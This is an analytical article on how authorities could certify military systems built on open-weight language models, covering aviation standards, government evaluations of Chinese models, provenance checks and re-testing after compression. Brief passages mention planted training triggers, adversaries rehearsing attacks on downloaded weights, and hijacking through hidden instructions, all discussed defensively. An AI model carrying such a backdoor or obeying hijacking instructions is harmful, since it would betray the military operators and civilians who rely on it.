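An army that builds a system on an open-weight model still has to decide whether the system is fit to use. Certification is an authority's formal finding that a specific version of a system meets stated requirements for a stated use. The authority may never deal with the company that trained the model, in which case its evidence has to come from the weights and from whoever built the system around them.

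### How certification works

Civil aviation has some of the strictest procedures for approving software. Suppose a company writes software that warns pilots when they fly too low. It first writes a requirement, such as sounding an alarm within one second of the aircraft dropping below 150 metres. A reviewer must be able to trace each requirement to particular lines of code and the tests of those lines, and trace the code and tests back to the requirement. The company that applies for approval is responsible for the evidence and for fixing faults. The approval covers one version, so if the company changes the software, it must work out which evidence the change affects and produce that evidence again.

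The approval also covers a particular use. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, give the example of type certification, in which an aviation authority approves one aircraft design against specific airworthiness requirements. There is no standard test for a "generic" vehicle.

Authorities want more evidence when a failure could do more harm. Aviation grades software from level A, where a failure could destroy the aircraft, to level E, where a failure would not affect safety. Many other industries use safety integrity levels, which limit the chance that a system fails when it is needed. The last column of the table below adds the number of failure-free tests that would support each level with 95 percent confidence.

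| Safety integrity level | Permitted chance of failure when needed | Clean tests to support it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% | 30 |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 300 |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 30,000 |

These numbers are minimums, and an authority will also ask how the engineers built the system.

Military safety engineering follows similar logic. Khlaaf and Myers West cite MIL-STD-882, a Pentagon standard under which engineers eliminate hazards where possible, reduce the others and compare the remaining risk with thresholds for what is acceptable.

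Neural networks fit this procedure badly, according to the aerospace engineers Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. Nobody can trace a requirement to particular weights, because people cannot interpret the weights. The share of code that tests have run, a standard measure of thoroughness for ordinary software, also stops being useful. Every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test can score 100 percent.

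### Where standards for machine learning stand

The European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, began with guidance that calls for a record of how a company produced each version of a model, from the raw data to the final file. EASA initially accepts only models that finish learning before they enter service, and it accepts none in components at level A or B.

The FAA, the American regulator, prefers to learn from individual projects. The best-known is a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that suggests a suitable cruising altitude to the pilot, such as a fuel-efficient one. The FAA and Collins agreed on what evidence would show that the network met existing rules. They deliberately chose an easy case, in which the software is level D and the pilot can ignore its advice.

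Both regulators are helping to write a joint standard, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. Its first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, according to *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the standard's developers, SAE International and EUROCAE. They hoped to publish the standard in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, with a target date of December 31.

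Even when it appears, the standard's first issue will go no higher than level C. It will cover only supervised learning, in which developers train a model on examples with known answers, and leave reinforcement learning for a later issue. Developers normally use reinforcement learning to train large language models, so the standard will probably offer no way to certify them. It also excludes information security, which a military certifier would almost certainly have to consider.

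The FAA worries that the draft concentrates on how companies develop a model and pays too little attention to the finished product, while EASA asks for development records. This disagreement matters a great deal for open-weight models. Someone who has only downloaded the weights can measure the model's errors and its sensitivity to small changes in the input, as the FAA wants, but cannot reconstruct the records that EASA asks for.

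Armed forces can set their own rules, and some have begun to adapt them. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) proposes that defence organisations prepare for assurance, establish it, and maintain it for as long as a system operates. This is only a proposal, and the Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons still specifies no error rate.

### What a certifier gains from public weights

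A certifier who downloads an open-weight model has a copy that nobody can alter remotely. A closed model can also stay fixed on an isolated network, as Claude did, but the certifier usually cannot keep a copy. With open weights, an investigator could load the same file ten years later and repeat the request that preceded a bad strike.

With open weights, testing is limited only by time and computing power. A certifier can run secret military questions without showing them to the developer. It can also record the model's internal activity as the model processes a report, and compare the cases the model gets right with those it gets wrong. TechSpot reported that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that "safety and security is frankly enhanced with open-source". This is a fair point about inspection, though NVIDIA sells the chips that open models run on, and researchers still cannot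 read a model's weights the way they read code.

The best public demonstration comes from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on rented chips in April 2026 (CAISI, 2026). CAISI first reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores, on difficult science questions, to confirm that it had set the model up correctly. DeepSeek's results suggested that V4 was about as capable as leading American models released two months earlier. CAISI's own tests, some of which were not public, put it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, so it could not have picked the ones on which V4 did badly.

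Moonshot's Kimi K3 was harder to evaluate, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The British and American institutes published the assessment on July 23, days before Moonshot was due to release the weights. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, they ran only a selection of their cyber tests and had to estimate its overall cyber ability from 41 tasks.

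### What the government's tests of Chinese models cover

CAISI's first DeepSeek evaluation compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, and the American models did better in nearly every category, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. Since then, the gap has mattered less for some tasks. In July 2026, CAISI judged that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and about as good overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released seven months earlier.

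In security tests, GLM-5.2 seemed to resist hijacking through hidden instructions better than other Chinese open models. But it helped with developing cyberattacks and answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did. Since users can remove an open model's safeguards, a certifier should give little weight to whether the model refuses harmful requests and much more to whether it resists hijacking.

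In an earlier test, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking was heavily censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. An intelligence unit that tested the model in English and then used it to summarise Chinese documents could miss this censorship.

CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also promotes American AI, but it publishes enough about its methods for others to repeat the public parts of its tests. Its slow release of results has been a bigger weakness. A former State Department official wrote in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of the model's release, but that the results then stayed inside the government for months.

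None of these evaluations certifies a model for military use, since they measure only general abilities and some security risks.

### What public weights leave out

Most developers of open-weight models do not publish their training data. Without it, a certifier cannot check whether the model was trained on the test questions, or on enough examples of what it must recognise. NVIDIA is one exception, having released much of the data for some of its Nemotron models.

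Most open licences give everyone the right to modify and repair an AI system with or without its original supplier, which the Pentagon now wants. This solves an old military problem. Trope's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* recounts how the US Army and Air Force struggled to change their maintenance plans for equipment such as the C-17 and F-22 because they had not bought the rights to the technical data.

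But the right to repair a model is of limited use to an army that lacks the skill or the data to do so. Open licences also usually disclaim any warranty, so the developer has no duty to fix faults or even tell users about them. Somebody else has to accept that responsibility before an authority can certify the system. The obvious candidate is the integrator, which would have to watch for newly discovered faults, correct them and repeat the tests for as long as the system stays in service.

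Hidden tampering is harder to deal with, because someone may have planted a trigger during training that ordinary tests are unlikely to find. *Mind the Gap* (2024) argues that commercial foundation models (large general-purpose models adapted for many tasks) give enemies more ways to attack military systems. Publishing the weights adds to the danger in one respect, because an enemy can download the same model and practise attacks on it in private until one works.

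A certifier can still reduce the risk by checking where a model came from:

- The hash and signature of the file should match those of the original developer. This rules out changes after release, though it says nothing about the training data.
- Some older file formats can carry programs that run when a computer loads the weights, so the certifier should insist on a format that holds only numbers.
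- The integrator should list the base model, every later round of fine-tuning, the data used and the tools that converted the files.
- Statistical tests of ancestry can check that list. A supplier might sell a fine-tuned Qwen model as its own work, but it has to hand over the weights to get a certificate, so the certifier has the access that Meta lacks when it suspects a foreign army of using Llama.

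### A compressed and fine-tuned model

Suppose a certificate covers a language model with 70 billion weights that reads soldiers' reports from the area around a planned strike and flags any that mention an ambulance. Each weight takes up 16 bits, so the model's file is 140 GB, and the certificate lists the file's hash. To run the model on a computer in a vehicle, an integrator compresses the weights to 4 bits each, which shrinks the file to about 35 GB, and then fine-tunes the model on old reports.

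Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the compression program takes a small group of weights, chooses a step size for the group and rounds each weight to the nearest step. With a step of 0.1, a weight of 0.234 becomes 0.2. Almost every weight changes a little, and the new file has a completely different hash. The hash would differ just as much if the integrator had swapped in another model, so it cannot show how much the behaviour has changed.

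Fine-tuning can change how the model behaves without changing the hash of the 35 GB file, if the integrator keeps the fine-tuned weights in a separate file. A new certificate would need to list both files, along with the software, the standing instructions and the type of computer.

The certifier can check the compression by repeating it. If the method involves no randomness, the same program and settings should turn the original file into an identical 35 GB file. Fine-tuning is harder to reproduce exactly because chips round numbers in slightly different ways. The certifier would need the training data and a record of the settings to repeat it.

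| Evidence from the first certificate | Does it still count? |
|---|---|
| Origin of the 140 GB file | Yes, if records link it to the new files |
| What the developer disclosed about training data | Yes, but the integrator must add its own data |
| Requirements and list of hazards | Yes, if the use is the same; the vehicle may add hazards |
| Test questions and marking rules | Yes, if the integrator did not train on them |
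| Accuracy, refusals and resistance to attack | No, all need new tests |
| Speed and reliability on the old computer | No |
| Trials with operators | Only if the model's mistakes and the screen are much the same |

EASA's guidance would lead to a similar answer. It requires a company to document any conversion of a model and show that the conversion did not make the model's behaviour worse. Moving the model to a different computer also requires an analysis of which evidence the company must produce again.

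The new tests should compare the two versions report by report, because a total can hide a dangerous change. Suppose the original model handled 9,700 of 10,000 reports correctly and the new one handles 9,690. The new version may have failed on 150 reports that the original got right and succeeded on 140 that the original got wrong. If 400 of the reports mention ambulances, and these include 40 of the new failures but none of the improvements, the error rate on reports that mention them has risen by 10 percentage points.

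If the certificate requires the model to miss fewer than 0.1 percent of ambulances, the integrator needs about 3,000 new tests on reports that mention an ambulance, with no failures. At one report a second, the tests would take 50 minutes. Collecting 3,000 realistic reports that the integrator has not used for training would take far longer, so most of the time saved comes from being able to reuse them.

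### NVIDIA and Reflection AI

In May 2026, the Pentagon took a step towards using open models on its classified networks by including NVIDIA and the start-up Reflection AI among the eight companies it cleared for them. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) quotes Emil Michael describing open source as "a new effort here at the department". He wanted several suppliers after the dispute with Anthropic.

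NVIDIA's agreement centres on its Nemotron models, which can carry out multi-step tasks, according to TechSpot. Reflection called its agreement a "shared understanding" and a "first step", which may mean the two sides had not settled the details. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the eight companies were already under contract and others were still finalising terms. The department did not say when the models would arrive or what it would pay.

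Reflection had no public model to evaluate at the time. In July, Warren asked the Pentagon why it had chosen the company and by what criteria. On October 8, *$25 Billion Reflection AI, Backed By Nvidia* (Prior, 2026) reported that Reflection had still not shipped a product.

Under the announcement, the companies' AI may run on networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7, which handle secret and more sensitive data. This approval covers where the software may run and what data it may handle. It does not certify the models, though a buyer could easily mistake it for certification. Certifying a targeting tool would require evidence of its error rate at targeting.

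The Pentagon will often receive these models inside another company's product. *Palantir Unveils NVIDIA Nemotron-Powered Engine for Agencies* (Edwards, 2026) describes a Palantir system that lets US agencies run and control open models on their own premises or networks. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by September officials were also discussing early deployments of "military-tuned" models. A certifier would have to test the tuned version inside the finished product, whichever company trained the original.

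### Whether commercial models can meet a weapon's safety standard

Khlaaf and her colleagues argue that no amount of this testing will make today's commercial foundation models acceptable in weapons. Khlaaf and Myers West draw on the history of nuclear power, where society first decided how much risk it would accept and engineers then had to show that a plant met the limit. They argue that AI companies have reversed this order by choosing their own tests and then treating good results as evidence of safety. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) also finds that the testing of language models is largely self-regulated and poorly matched to real-world risks.

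They argue that a general-purpose model can fail in more ways than software built for one task, and that war produces situations missing from the model's training data. They also argue that errors build up when one system feeds another. A mistranslated phone call, for instance, might put a person on a list that a second program uses to propose targets. Khlaaf said in DefenseScoop that commercial models pose a much greater safety and security threat than models built for military purposes.

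Khlaaf applies the same standard to decision support, because people tend to trust a computer's suggestion even when they can reject it. She argues that if Anthropic considers its models too unreliable for autonomous weapons, they must also be too unreliable to recommend targets. *Assured autonomy* (2025) cites a related proposal by the engineer Missy Cummings to ban the use of generative AI to "control, direct, guide or govern any weapon" until researchers can predict its false outputs.

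Khlaaf says that generative models are often around 50 percent accurate, though that figure doesn't apply to every task. The best model in CAISI's DeepSeek comparison answered 96 percent of one set of advanced science questions correctly. Even so, a 4 percent failure rate would only reach safety integrity level 1. The comparison is rough because exam questions are meant to be hard, but it shows that a model can impress its users and still fall far short of what engineers expect from a safety-critical system.

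Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, agree that a good benchmark score does not make a vehicle or drone safe. They propose a different approach, in which safety would not depend on trusting the model. The model might turn camera images into a list of objects with positions and confidence levels, and a separate program would apply fixed rules to that list. A monitor would watch the whole system and hand control to a simpler, verified program if something went wrong.

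The second check for the ambulance tool could be a list of ambulance positions that hospitals report. Suppose the model misses 1 percent of ambulances and the list misses 5 percent. If their failures are unrelated, together they miss only 0.05 percent, which meets level 3. But if fighting has cut the phone lines in the same places where soldiers write hurried reports, the list might miss half of the ambulances that the model misses, and together they would miss 0.5 percent, ten times as many.

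The system approach therefore depends on finding checks that still work when the model fails. A rule against striking ambulances will not protect an ambulance that the model has labelled a lorry if the rule relies only on that label. Zheng and colleagues recognise this problem and present their work as a research agenda for civilian vehicles and drones. A civilian drone can often land when its monitor detects a fault, but holding a weapon's fire is not safe for a ship's crew when a missile is approaching.

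Both sides say that nobody can assess these systems in the abstract and that evaluators must look at specific uses. The AI Now Institute, where Khlaaf works, favours a moratorium on military AI until there is enough evidence. *ARMOR 2025* falls between the two positions. In its tests, models were better at spotting facts in a military scenario than at weighing competing values, and it describes general-purpose models as premature for decision support without additional controls.

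The case for certifying a narrow use is strongest where someone can easily check the answer, as with a tool that flags reports for an officer to read. It is much weaker for a tool that recommends targets from many kinds of data, because there may be no independent way to tell before the strike that a recommendation is wrong. The Collins network does not settle the question, because it is tiny and was trained only for the one job it does.

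Khlaaf and Myers West also reject average human performance as the standard. One reason to agree is that analysts make different mistakes, so a colleague may catch them. But if the army installs the same model in 200 headquarters, one fault can produce the same wrong answer in all of them at once.
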